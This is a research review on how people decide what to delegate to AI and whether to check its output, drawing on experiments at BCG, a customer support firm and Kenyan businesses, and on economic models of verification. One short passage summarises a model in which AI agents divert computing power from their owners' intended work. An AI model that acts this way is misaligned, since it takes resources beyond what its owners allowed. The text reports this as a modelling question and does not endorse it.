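It is sensible to assume that a person who can solve hard problems can also solve easier ones, but the same assumption can make a better AI more dangerous. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will reasonably assume that it can do the easy ones. She gives it all her mathematics and gets more wrong answers than she would have from the weaker model, which she would have trusted only with arithmetic.

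They found a hint of this pattern in real models. Using a statistical model of how people generalise, they compared people's likely expectations of eight language models with how those models performed. GPT-4 matched expectations best when mistakes and missed opportunities mattered equally. It matched them worst when mistakes mattered so much that a person would want to be 99% sure before delegating. However, the differences between models at the 99% threshold were very small, and all eight models are long out of date.

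*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers an explanation called human projection, in which people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. On a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people failed each problem. Yet participants' estimates of ChatGPT's chances fell by about three percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed.

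They then tested whether experience corrects this. Participants made 60 decisions, each time giving a problem to a human or to an AI and then seeing whether the answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with that policy and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the same AI as a plain "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Even so, many people saw dozens of results and still concluded that an AI that beats humans at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones.

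In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find something similar but mostly didn't. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

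Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an AI having strange weaknesses as long as they can see what those weaknesses are. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else, and nobody finds that confusing. A tool in their experiment failed on all the simplest diagrams, which was an equally obvious pattern. Most of the failures that novices don't anticipate are much less obvious.

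The bids also suggest that people learn too little from what they see. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to keep performing as it had, would have bid about 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Participants' bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. This may be partly because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their ability to.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three unrelated tasks with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After each answer, people changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy by about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. They also carried their opinion from one task to the next.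 Someone who finished a task believing the AI was 90% accurate began the next with an estimate about 12 percentage points higher than someone who had finished at 50%.

Some such carry-over seems reasonable, although Biswas and colleagues treat all of it as irrational. An AI that is good at one thing is often good at others, so a person with no other information should give that some weight. But people give it too much weight and are slow to revise their view. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

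### Telling people about the task or the AI

If people choose badly because they lack information, giving them that information could help. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 240 people to predict whether someone earned a high income, and let them make each prediction themselves or delegate it to AI.

Some participants learned facts about the task, such as how many people in a given occupation had high incomes, which is roughly what an experienced financial adviser would already know. Others learned how accurate the AI was for people with a given characteristic. A third group learned both, and a control group learned neither.

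Information about the task made people delegate less, and information about the AI made them delegate more. Neither significantly improved the combined results of person and AI on its own, and only the group given both did better. This is the most direct comparison of task knowledge with knowledge of the AI. The result makes sense because choosing what to delegate means comparing your own ability with the AI's. A person who learns only that she is better than she thought, or only that the AI is, will delegate less or more without knowing whether she has shifted the right work.

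### Skill, self-knowledge and knowledge of the AI

In principle, a person could delegate perfectly by knowing exactly what she can do or exactly what the AI can do. In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, she could keep the photographs she knew she could label and delegate the rest, or delegate those she knew the AI could label and keep the rest. Either way, she and the AI would together label 89.9% of the photographs correctly, because they would get every photograph right that at least one of them could label. People need some knowledge of both only because their knowledge of each is incomplete.

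People who are more skilled at a task can do more of it themselves, but skill helps them choose what to give to AI only if it also makes them better at recognising the limits of their ability. There is little evidence that it does. The estate agents judged their own accuracy less well than the finance workers did, and neither group was good at it. Fügener and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training hardly improved metaknowledge, and some in which experts had less of it than beginners.

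Self-knowledge matters less when the AI is much better than the person. The estate agents without charts had an average error of €335,000, and dividing the flats perfectly between them and the AI would have cut it to about €92,000. Delegating every flat would have achieved roughly nine tenths of that improvement, so the agents needed to know little more than that the AI was better than they were. With the photographs, the AI was only slightly better than people. Delegating every photograph would have achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement, and the rest depended on knowing which ones to delegate.

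Even there, knowledge of the AI helped a lot. The rule that reached 87.0% used the classifier's confidence in each photograph and people's average score, but no information about what any particular person was good at. So a novice probably benefits most from knowing how reliable the AI is on the specific kind of work she wants to delegate. A general understanding of AI is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who knew more about AI expected it to be more accurate, but this knowledge had no reliable effect on what they delegated.

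Choosing well also doesn't guarantee that delegation is safe. The best possible division of the photographs would still have left one in ten mislabelled, because neither the person nor the AI could identify them. An agent who sensibly delegated every flat would still have been wrong about the price by €114,000 on average.

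## If expertise matters, why do beginners often gain most from AI?

Several of the best-known studies of AI at work found that beginners gain more from it than experts do. If people need expertise to delegate well, beginners should gain less. These findings are the strongest evidence against that claim, but how much they count depends on who had matched the AI to the work.

The most famous of these studies took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that hires about 1% of applicants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) analysed realistic work by 758 BCG consultants. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training course in using it. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

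About half of the consultants planned a new shoe for an imaginary footwear company. The project had 18 sub-tasks, such as proposing ten ideas for a neglected sport, dividing the market into types of customer and writing a press release. Consultants with AI finished 12% more sub-tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the averages were 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training.

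Every consultant had first done a similar task without AI, and the researchers used their scores on it to split them into a stronger and a weaker half. Somers reports in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity* that with AI, the weaker half improved on their first score by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that AI "works as a skill leveler".

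Those two percentages probably exaggerate the levelling. Scores depend partly on luck, so people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next, and people who do well tend to do worse, with or without AI. This effect could be large here, because a consultant who scored a full point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second. It would be fairer to compare weak consultants who had AI with weak consultants who didn't. AI raised the average score by about 30%, so it probably helped both halves, but the difference between their gains may be much smaller than the difference between 43% and 17%.

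The weaker half were also hardly novices, because they had passed one of the most selective hiring processes in business and were working in their own field.

Other studies found a similar pattern, though. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment with law school exams in which AI greatly helped the weakest students and made the best ones do worse. *Verified, not generated* (2026), on AI study materials for a university course, cites research in which inexperienced online sales staff gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced staff.

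### A task chosen to defeat the AI

The other half of BCG's consultants had to advise a chief executive which of the company's three brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The notes contained details that changed the right answer, and GPT-4 usually chose the wrong brand if someone just pasted in the instructions and files.

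Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance, but there's no sign that the training helped. If the groups were equally able to begin with, then among consultants who could have solved the problem alone, at least 16% got it wrong with GPT-4 and at least 29% got it wrong with GPT-4 and training.

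Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the memos by how well they were argued would have had a harder time spotting the bad advice.

On this task, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, whereas on the shoe project their inexperience made no clear difference. But that figure combines consultants who used AI with those who didn't, so it isn't evidence that experience helped anyone notice GPT-4's mistake.

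In this experiment, the researchers and senior BCG staff sorted the tasks beforehand. They tested both assignments on GPT-4 and revised them several times, until it did well on the shoe project and badly on the brands. According to One Useful Thing, it was hard to find a task that people would consistently do better than the AI. Each consultant did only one of the assignments and didn't have to work out which kind it was. So the gains on the shoe project show how much weaker workers benefit after someone has picked suitable work for the AI, which, according to the argument, a novice can't do.

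GPT-4 is out of date, and a current model might well choose the right brand. Tasks like this one are presumably rarer now, which lowers the risk for everyone. But they may also be harder to anticipate, since people who have seen an AI succeed at nearly everything have less reason to expect it to fail.

### New support agents

Novices gained even more clearly in a real workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that sells business software. During chats with customers, an AI that ran on a version of GPT-3 suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. With the AI, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

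With AI, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job saw no gain. Agents with AI and two months' experience did as well as agents without AI who had been there for more than six months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no strong evidence that the weak agents were just recovering from a bad spell.

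The people who gain most from AI don't necessarily perform best. The weakest agents' 36% improvement was about half a problem per hour, which implies that they went from solving roughly 1.4 problems per hour to 1.9. That only brought them close to the average before the AI was introduced.

The company and its AI supplier had done most of the sorting before any agent saw a suggestion. The supplier trained the AI on past chats, labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. Customer support also suited the technology because the same kinds of problem recur. If the AI had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion and the agent had to manage alone.

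But the agents did some sorting themselves, following only 38% of the suggestions on average. Weaker agents followed about as many as stronger ones, so novices turned down most of what the AI offered and still gained a lot. This is better evidence that novices can choose well than anything in the BCG experiment.

But deciding whether to send a suggested reply is easier than most of the decisions a novice makes about AI. The customer answers within minutes, and if the problem is still there, the agent can try something else. The gains also don't seem to have come from rejecting suggestions. The agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month with the AI improved by close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

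The best agents don't seem to have been any better at choosing which of the AI's suggestions to follow. They came to follow more of them as quickly as everyone else did, even though the AI was making their work slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that even top agents saw little point in writing a better reply when an adequate one was already on the screen.

### Where weaker users gained nothing

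Small business owners in Kenya had much less help in choosing. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 entrepreneurs, some of whom received business advice from a GPT-4 assistant. Those who did could ask it about anything and decided for themselves what to do with the answers.

The trial found no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the trial did just over 15% better with the AI, and those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. They differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, reports that the stronger owners were more likely to act on advice specific to their business,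 while the weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations.

This is almost exactly what we would expect from the argument. The AI gave a mixture of good and bad advice, and people did well if they could tell which was which. Another possible explanation is that owners of thriving shops had more money to put good advice into practice, or more room to recover from bad advice. The 15% and 8% figures are also uncertain, because they come from splitting up a trial with no clear overall effect.

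Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, looked at people doing work from another occupation. They asked employees of IG, a British financial technology company, to outline an article for its website and then write it. Some of the employees wrote such articles for a living, some were marketing specialists who didn't, and some were data scientists and software developers. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports their average scores, which IG executives awarded on a scale from 1 to 5:

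| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Data scientists and developers | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, everyone's outlines were about equally good. The data scientists and developers still wrote worse articles than the others, and AI didn't improve their articles, since the data scientists and developers without it scored 3.42. Only 78 people took part, about 13 for each combination of occupation and AI access, so small differences in the table mean little.

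*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) draws on interviews with participants to explain the result, and reports that the technical staff often made the AI's text worse by editing it. They removed phrases that sounded like marketing, cut the articles below the length that search engines favour, and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. Outlines, by contrast, follow a template, and even a novice can judge suggestions for them.

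If that explanation is right, some of the technical staff delegated too little and might have scored higher by handing in the AI's draft unchanged. But Harvard Business Review says many of them simply copied and pasted the AI's suggestions, which suggests the drafts needed improvements they couldn't make. Scoring an unedited draft would show how much harm the editing did.

Novices can also go wrong before the AI produces anything. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the British public to read about a patient and say what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Three chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked.

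The users often left out important symptoms, and sometimes overlooked the right condition when the chatbot mentioned it. Deciding which symptoms to mention takes some medical knowledge, and they had kept that task for themselves without realising it was difficult. Those chatbots are old now, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. All of the participants were laypeople, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have gained more from the same chatbots.

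### What narrows the gap and what widens it

AI can narrow the gap between strong and weak workers even if nobody chooses well what to delegate. Suppose an AI's answer scores 6 out of 10 and people pass it on mostly unchanged. Someone who would have scored 4 alone gains about two points, while someone who would have scored 5.5 gains about half a point. If the AI's answer scores only 2, both end up near 2, and the better worker loses more. Because the gap narrows in both cases, a narrower gap suggests that people relied on the AI but doesn't show whether they were right to.

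Gaps are more likely to widen when people have to select from what the AI offers, adapt it or add to it, because then their own skill affects the result again. The studies fit this fairly well:

| Work | Who matched the AI to the work? | How easily could users see a bad answer? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | The company and its AI supplier | Often, from the customer's response | New and weak agents most |
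| Shoe project | Researchers and BCG, so that the AI would do well | It seldom mattered | Weaker consultants most |
| Choice of brand | Researchers and BCG, so that the AI would fail | Only with careful reading | Nobody on average |
| Article outlines | The researchers, who set both tasks | Fairly easily | People from other occupations most |
| Finished articles | The researchers, who set both tasks | Easily only with some knowledge of marketing | Not the technical staff |
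| Business advice | The owners themselves | Mostly after acting on it | Stronger owners, while weaker ones lost |

*Verified, not generated* offers the simpler explanation that AI does harm or widens gaps when the user, rather than the organisation providing the AI, decides what to accept. That explains the Kenyan trial but not all of the others. The support agents decided which replies to send, and IG's technical staff decided which suggestions to put in their outlines, and both groups did well. It seems to matter more whether the decision is one a novice can make, and whether a wrong one becomes obvious in time to correct it.

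Time limits also affect who gains. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment from earlier in 2026 in which AI narrowed differences in skill when people had little time and helped experts more when time was unlimited. This is probably because a novice with AI can produce a complete piece of work in half an hour, while an expert needs longer than that to question and correct it.

Their own study, in which participants had 30 minutes with an AI agent, shows this happening with a 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had to build a statistical model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. Unless participants intervened, the agent tended to invent that record from other columns in the data and then predict it from the same columns, which gave a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more.

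On average, the novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts', but it scored 50% for validity, meaning whether the analysis made sense, compared with 59% for experts. Anyone who judged the work by how finished it looked would have concluded that the AI had put the novices ahead. Among the 15 people who got as far as building a model, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts had the circular error in their models, and none of them noticed. That is too few people to tell whether experts are less likely to make the error, but enough to show that expertise often doesn't prevent it.

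Stakes are the hardest condition to compare, because the studies also differ in everything else. The BCG consultants' bonuses depended partly on their performance, and many still accepted a wrong answer. The Kenyan owners were risking their own income. A support agent who sends a bad reply usually wastes a few minutes of a 40-minute chat. These comparisons don't show that high stakes widen gaps, but high stakes do make a gap worse for the people on the losing side.

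### What is left of the argument

The support agents are a good counterexample to the strong claim that safe delegation takes either skill in the task or luck. Agents in their first month let an AI draft many of their replies, and they did better work as a result. Their employer had first tried the system on a small group and tracked how it performed, so they weren't just lucky.

To find out that the AI was good at the job, the company needed records of how long each chat took, whether it solved the problem and whether the customer was satisfied. Somebody who knows nothing about business software can keep those records. This is the kind of evidence Goldman thought a novice could use to judge an expert, but collected from millions of chats. A defender of the strong claim could reply that expertise was still involved, since the AI had learned from the company's best agents, but that only explains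 how the AI became good at the job.

All of these studies are consistent with the weak claim that people need some way to find out which parts are safe. Novices gained most where an organisation had already found this out, but weaker users gained nothing or did worse when they had only their own judgement and errors were hard to see, as with the Kenyan businesses and the finished articles. The choice of brand complicates this, because most of those consultants could have solved the problem themselves. Skill in a task helps people catch the AI's errors only if they use it to check the answer, and they have little reason to check an answer that looks plausible.

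An average gain is also a lower standard than safety. The support agents resolved about 82% of their chats before they had the AI and only slightly more with it, so more than one chat in seven still ended without a solution. A software company can accept that because the customer can ask again. A shop owner who does her tax return with AI usually gets no such second chance before she files. She is in much the same position as a new support agent if she uses a product that its maker has tested on thousands of returns like hers and that leaves alone the deductions it handles badly, but she is closer to the entrepreneurs in Kenya if she asks a general chatbot and picks the advice that sounds right.

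## When do people have reason to skip checking?

Some of the BCG consultants who recommended the wrong brand could have found the right one without AI. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much. But even someone who knows exactly how often an AI is wrong can have good reason not to check its work, because checking takes effort and an error may mostly harm other people.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically. A worker decides whether to delegate a single task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. She knows how often she and the AI succeed, and she always does what is best for herself. Her employer can't control her choice and cares mainly about whether the task succeeds. In some cases she still over-delegates, meaning she gives the AI work that would have turned out better if she had done it herself or checked it.

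### Success, cost and stakes

The worker chooses d, the probability that she delegates the task, and s, the effort she puts into checking the AI's output. Both run from 0 to 1. The example below uses the paper's default values and a worker of medium speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p_w | Chance that the worker succeeds by hand | 75% |
| p_a | Chance that the AI succeeds | 65% |
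| α | The worker's skill at checking | Varies |
| φ(s) | Chance that she catches an AI error with effort s | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| β | The worker's speed | 0.5 |
| C_w | Her cost of doing the task by hand | 5(1 − β) = 2.5 |
| C_a | Cost of running the AI | 0 |
| C_v(s) | Her cost of checking with effort s | s |

The chance that the task succeeds is:

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

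The first term covers the times she does the task herself, and the second covers the times she delegates it and the AI gets it right. The third term covers the times the AI gets it wrong, but she catches the error and does the task successfully herself.

Her expected cost is:

d[C_v(s) + C_a] + [1 − d + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)]C_w

The first part is what she spends on checking and running the AI when she delegates. The second is what she spends on manual work, which she does in full if she doesn't delegate or if she catches an error and has to redo the task.

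In an arbitrary unit, a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure is worth −6, a difference of 14. For her employer, a success is worth 14 and a failure is worth −12, a difference of 26. The employer also bears 30% of her costs, for instance by paying for her time.

Her best choice is always to do the work herself (d = 0), delegate it without checking (d = 1 and s = 0), or delegate it and check (d = 1 and s above 0).

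### A worked example

If the worker does the task by hand, her expected payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2. If she delegates it and doesn't check, her expected payoff is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. She gains 1.1 because she saves 2.5 in effort and loses only 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 from the lower chance of success. Her employer loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 from the lower chance of success and saves only 0.75, for a net loss of 1.85.

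She could also check the AI's work. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to her, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If α is her skill at checking, the first bit of effort raises her chance of catching an error at a rate of 2α. This adds 2.8 × 2α = 5.6α to her payoff per unit of effort, while the effort itself lowers her payoff by 1 per unit. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

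| Checking skill (α) | Effort she chooses | AI errors she catches | Final success rate | Her gain over manual work | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or less | 0 | 0% | 65% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | 1.17 | −0.94 |
| 0.37 | 0.59 | 31% | 73% | 1.36 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 2.03 | 1.73 |

At the highest skill level, a worker and the AI do better together than either would alone. But if her skill is between 0.18 and 0.37, her employer would prefer that she do the task by hand, even though she checks the AI's work.

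This worker is slow but accurate, and unlike many novices, she does the task better than the AI. If she succeeded only 65% of the time, as the AI does, unchecked delegation wouldn't lower the success rate, and her employer would gain 0.75 from the saved effort. In this model, unchecked delegation hurts the employer only when the worker is better at the task than the AI. A novice who is worse than the AI may have good reason to delegate, though the result can still be too unreliable to use.

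### Why a small change can have a large effect

For a given amount of checking, every extra bit of delegation has the same value to the worker. If that value is positive, she delegates as much as possible, and if it is negative, she delegates nothing. Suppose two almost identical workers can't check at all, and delegating lowers each one's expected benefit by 1.4 because success is less likely. The first would save 1.41 in work by delegating, so she delegates and succeeds 65% of the time. The second would save only 1.39, so she does the task herself and succeeds 75% of the time.

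A worker's results can also get worse when she gets better at checking. Suppose a faster worker, with β = 0.8, can do the task by hand at a cost of 1. She does it by hand as long as her checking skill is below about 0.35. Just above that, she delegates everything and catches 35% of the AI's errors. Her success rate falls from 75% to 74%, and her employer loses about 0.2. The loss is small, and it disappears once her skill reaches about 0.39.

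Huang and colleagues added a small penalty that rises with the square of the share delegated. Workers near the threshold then delegated only part of the time, so the change was gradual, but over-delegation remained. It also remained when tasks varied in difficulty and workers could choose differently for each one.

### Better AI and worse results

The same reasoning explains how a somewhat better AI can lower quality. The medium-speed worker who can't check does the task by hand until the AI's success rate passes about 57%. If the AI improves from 56% to 58%, she switches to it, and her success rate falls from 75% to 58%. Her results then improve as the AI does, but her employer remains worse off than before she switched until the AI reaches about 72%. Above that, both gain from unchecked delegation. The drop in quality therefore occurs while the AI is good enough for her to delegate to it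 but still clearly worse than she is. Current AI has presumably passed that stage on many tasks.

So far, the worker has known the AI's success rate. If the medium-speed worker believes it is 70% when it is really 65%, the effect is modest. She needs a checking skill of 0.21 instead of 0.18 before she starts checking, and at the highest skill her success rate falls from 80.2% to 79.3%.

Overestimating the AI does more damage to the faster worker. If she can't check, she should do the task by hand, because by delegating she would gain 1 and lose 1.4. But she expects to lose only 0.7, so she delegates. Her success rate falls from 75% to 65%, she ends up 0.4 worse off, and her employer loses 2.3. Unlike the worker who delegates with accurate beliefs, she would change her mind if she knew how reliable the AI was. Knowing where the AI is reliable is therefore most useful to people whose choice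 depends on it. Underestimating the AI leads workers to do tasks by hand when delegating would benefit everyone.

### Training, rewards and shared incentives

Employers can respond by training people to check. Huang and colleagues compare this with training them to work faster. Assuming that equal improvements in checking and speed cost the same, they find that training in checking is usually the cheaper way to bring a worker up to the employer's standard. But a little training may not help. Raising the medium-speed worker's checking skill from 0 to 0.17 doesn't change what she does. When the faster worker's skill rises from 0.34 to 0.36, she starts delegating and does slightly worse.

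If the employer can see how much effort a worker puts into checking, it can pay for that effort. A payment of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which the medium-speed worker starts to check from 0.18 to 0.14. At the highest skill, it raises her success rate from 80.2% to 81.3%, and the employer gains even after paying her. In practice, it may be hard to pay for the right kind of effort. The shop owner who added up her receipts twice was visibly checking, and an employer who couldn't tell useful checks from useless ones would have paid her for it.

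The employer can also give the worker a larger share of the benefit when a task succeeds, which helps if she is close to a threshold. Suppose a worker can't check, and delegating spares her 1.45 units of manual work. If the employer transfers 1 unit of its benefit to her, she loses 1.5 units instead of 1.4 from the 10-point drop in success, so she goes back to doing the task by hand. But the medium-speed worker saves 2.5 units by delegating. To change her mind, the employer would have to give her more than 11 of the 14 units it gains from a success, so it would do better to accept her unchecked work.

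In Huang and colleagues' model, the employer gains more when it can choose the best transfer for each worker. Some of that gain comes from their assumption that larger transfers bring the employer an extra benefit through better motivation.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose a check takes a dollar's worth of effort and catches half of all errors. If the AI is wrong once in 100 tasks, checking raises accuracy by half a percentage point, so a worker needs a bonus of $200 per correct task to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, the worker needs $2,000. For most work, an employer could stop asking for checks at that point, so the problem is serious only where even a very rare error is unacceptable.

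Deadlines can make people more likely to skip checking. When Huang and colleagues limited the time for a task, some workers who would have done it by hand no longer could, and those among them who were poor at checking delegated it unchecked.

### What the model leaves out

These results are theoretical, and Huang and colleagues chose the default values to make the effects easy to see. The worker in the model has a single task, so the model can't represent errors that arise when two parts of a task don't fit together, as when the charity worker averaged a column in which the AI had entered zeros for blanks. The model also treats the worker's skills as fixed, so she doesn't learn from checking or get out of practice by delegating.

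Two of the model's assumptions seem too favourable to checking. The worker never mistakes a correct answer for an error. When she catches an error, she has her usual 75% chance of doing the task correctly, though the tasks that the AI gets wrong may well be harder for her too.

To illustrate how real data could fit the model, the researchers used records of 33 clinicians reading X-rays with and without AI. They worked through one clinician's figures for 38 cases, counting a case as a success only if the reading matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases and the AI in 36.8%. The clinician using AI succeeded in 39.5%. From these rates, they calculated that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

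These percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so that estimate depends on a single X-ray. The researchers also excluded cases in which a clinician had overridden a correct AI reading, because the model doesn't allow for that. They worked out how much a correct reading mattered to the clinician by assuming the clinician had checked exactly as much as was worthwhile. The data therefore can't show whether people behave like the worker in the model, and Huang and colleagues don't present them as a test.

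### When other people bear the risk

The worker and her employer disagree because she loses less from a failure than her employer does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies and the rest of society. It argues that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result.

In their model, the cost of doing a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long an error takes to become apparent, and *S* is the checker's experience. An error in a program may show up within milliseconds, but a bad investment in a start-up may take years. Experience lets experts anticipate the outcome without waiting for it, but they also charge more.

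Companies use AI for a task when it is cheaper than a person, but they can afford to check the result only if checking costs less than they are willing to pay. Suppose they can afford to check the easiest half of all tasks. If AI is cheaper than a person for the easiest 40%, people can check everything it does. If computing power doubles, AI becomes cheaper for the easiest 80%, and 30% of all tasks are then cheaper to give to AI but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

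A company may have good reason to use AI without checking its work, even when a check would be worth the cost to society. Suppose a $50 check would remove a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss. The check is worth $200 to society, but if customers and others would bear 90% of the loss, it is worth only $20 to the company, which will skip it. Competition adds to the pressure because a company that pays for checks has higher costs than one that doesn't. Catalini and colleagues therefore want companies to bear more of the losses they cause, through legal liability or compulsory insurance. In Murray's account of their work, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini describes the unchecked work as "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

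They also expect expertise in checking to become scarcer, because people gain experience by doing routine work, and fewer junior staff will become experts if AI takes over that work. In their formula, halving a person's experience doubles the cost of checking at the same wage.

Liability gets people to check only if they are able to. The shop owner already bears the cost of a mistake in her tax return, and she would gladly check the deductions if she could. A larger penalty wouldn't help her recognise a wrong deduction, but it might persuade her to pay an accountant. Liability would be more effective if it fell on the company that sold her the tax software, which can hire people who know the rules.

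### Does checking have to depend on people?

The argument of Catalini and colleagues depends on human time continuing to limit how much anyone can check. This is partly true by definition, because once a check becomes measurable, as when a program runs a test, they reclassify it as part of doing the task. Only work that still needs a person then counts as checking, and the definition doesn't establish how much of that work there is. Their evidence of rapid progress includes Murray's report that AI's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. But SWE-bench uses automated tests to mark the answers, so it is also an example of checking that hardly needs people.

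The more checking is left to people, the more the checked share of output falls when output grows. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula in which machines can do a share *m* of the checking and people have to do the rest. If *m* is 20% and people have time for half of their part, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the output gets checked. If output doubles and the number of people stays the same, that falls to 40%. But if machines can do 90% of the checking, the same doubling lowers the checked share only from 95% to 92.5%, and if they can do all of it, the share stays at 100%.

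That share isn't fixed either. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that checking may be expensive only because nobody has invested in tools for it. The design of the output also matters. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026), a scientist who sets out an argument clearly does that work once and saves time for everyone who checks it afterwards. An AI could likewise list each deduction next to the receipt and the tax rule it relied on, which an accountant could check much faster than a bare total. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) says companies often budget for AI before they budget for checking what it produces, but predicts that they will respond by automating low-risk checks and saving people's attention for the riskier ones.

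It is also uncertain whether companies spend too little on checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' intended work, and owners who can pay to reduce this. If every firm spends more on such control, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. The extra spending doesn't necessarily benefit society, but society can gain if firms together shift a little money from AI capacity to control. However, the agents in the model pursue their own goals, so the result may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

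*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) replies to these objections. A person remains accountable for the result, so even if an AI does the checking, a human with limited time eventually has to check the AI's work. Human inspectors also tend to miss rare errors, so people may get worse at finding errors as the AI makes fewer of them. Total harm can also grow while accuracy improves. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

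The last example is correct about the total, but each application is still half as likely to go wrong, which is what matters to somebody deciding whether to use the service once. Accountability also doesn't require a person to look at everything. An inspector who examines 1,000 randomly chosen tax returns can estimate the software's error rate about as accurately whether it has produced 100,000 returns or 10 million. She won't find a mistake in a particular shop owner's return unless that return is in her sample, but she can tell the owner how likely a mistake is.

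## Can a beginner learn where the AI is reliable?

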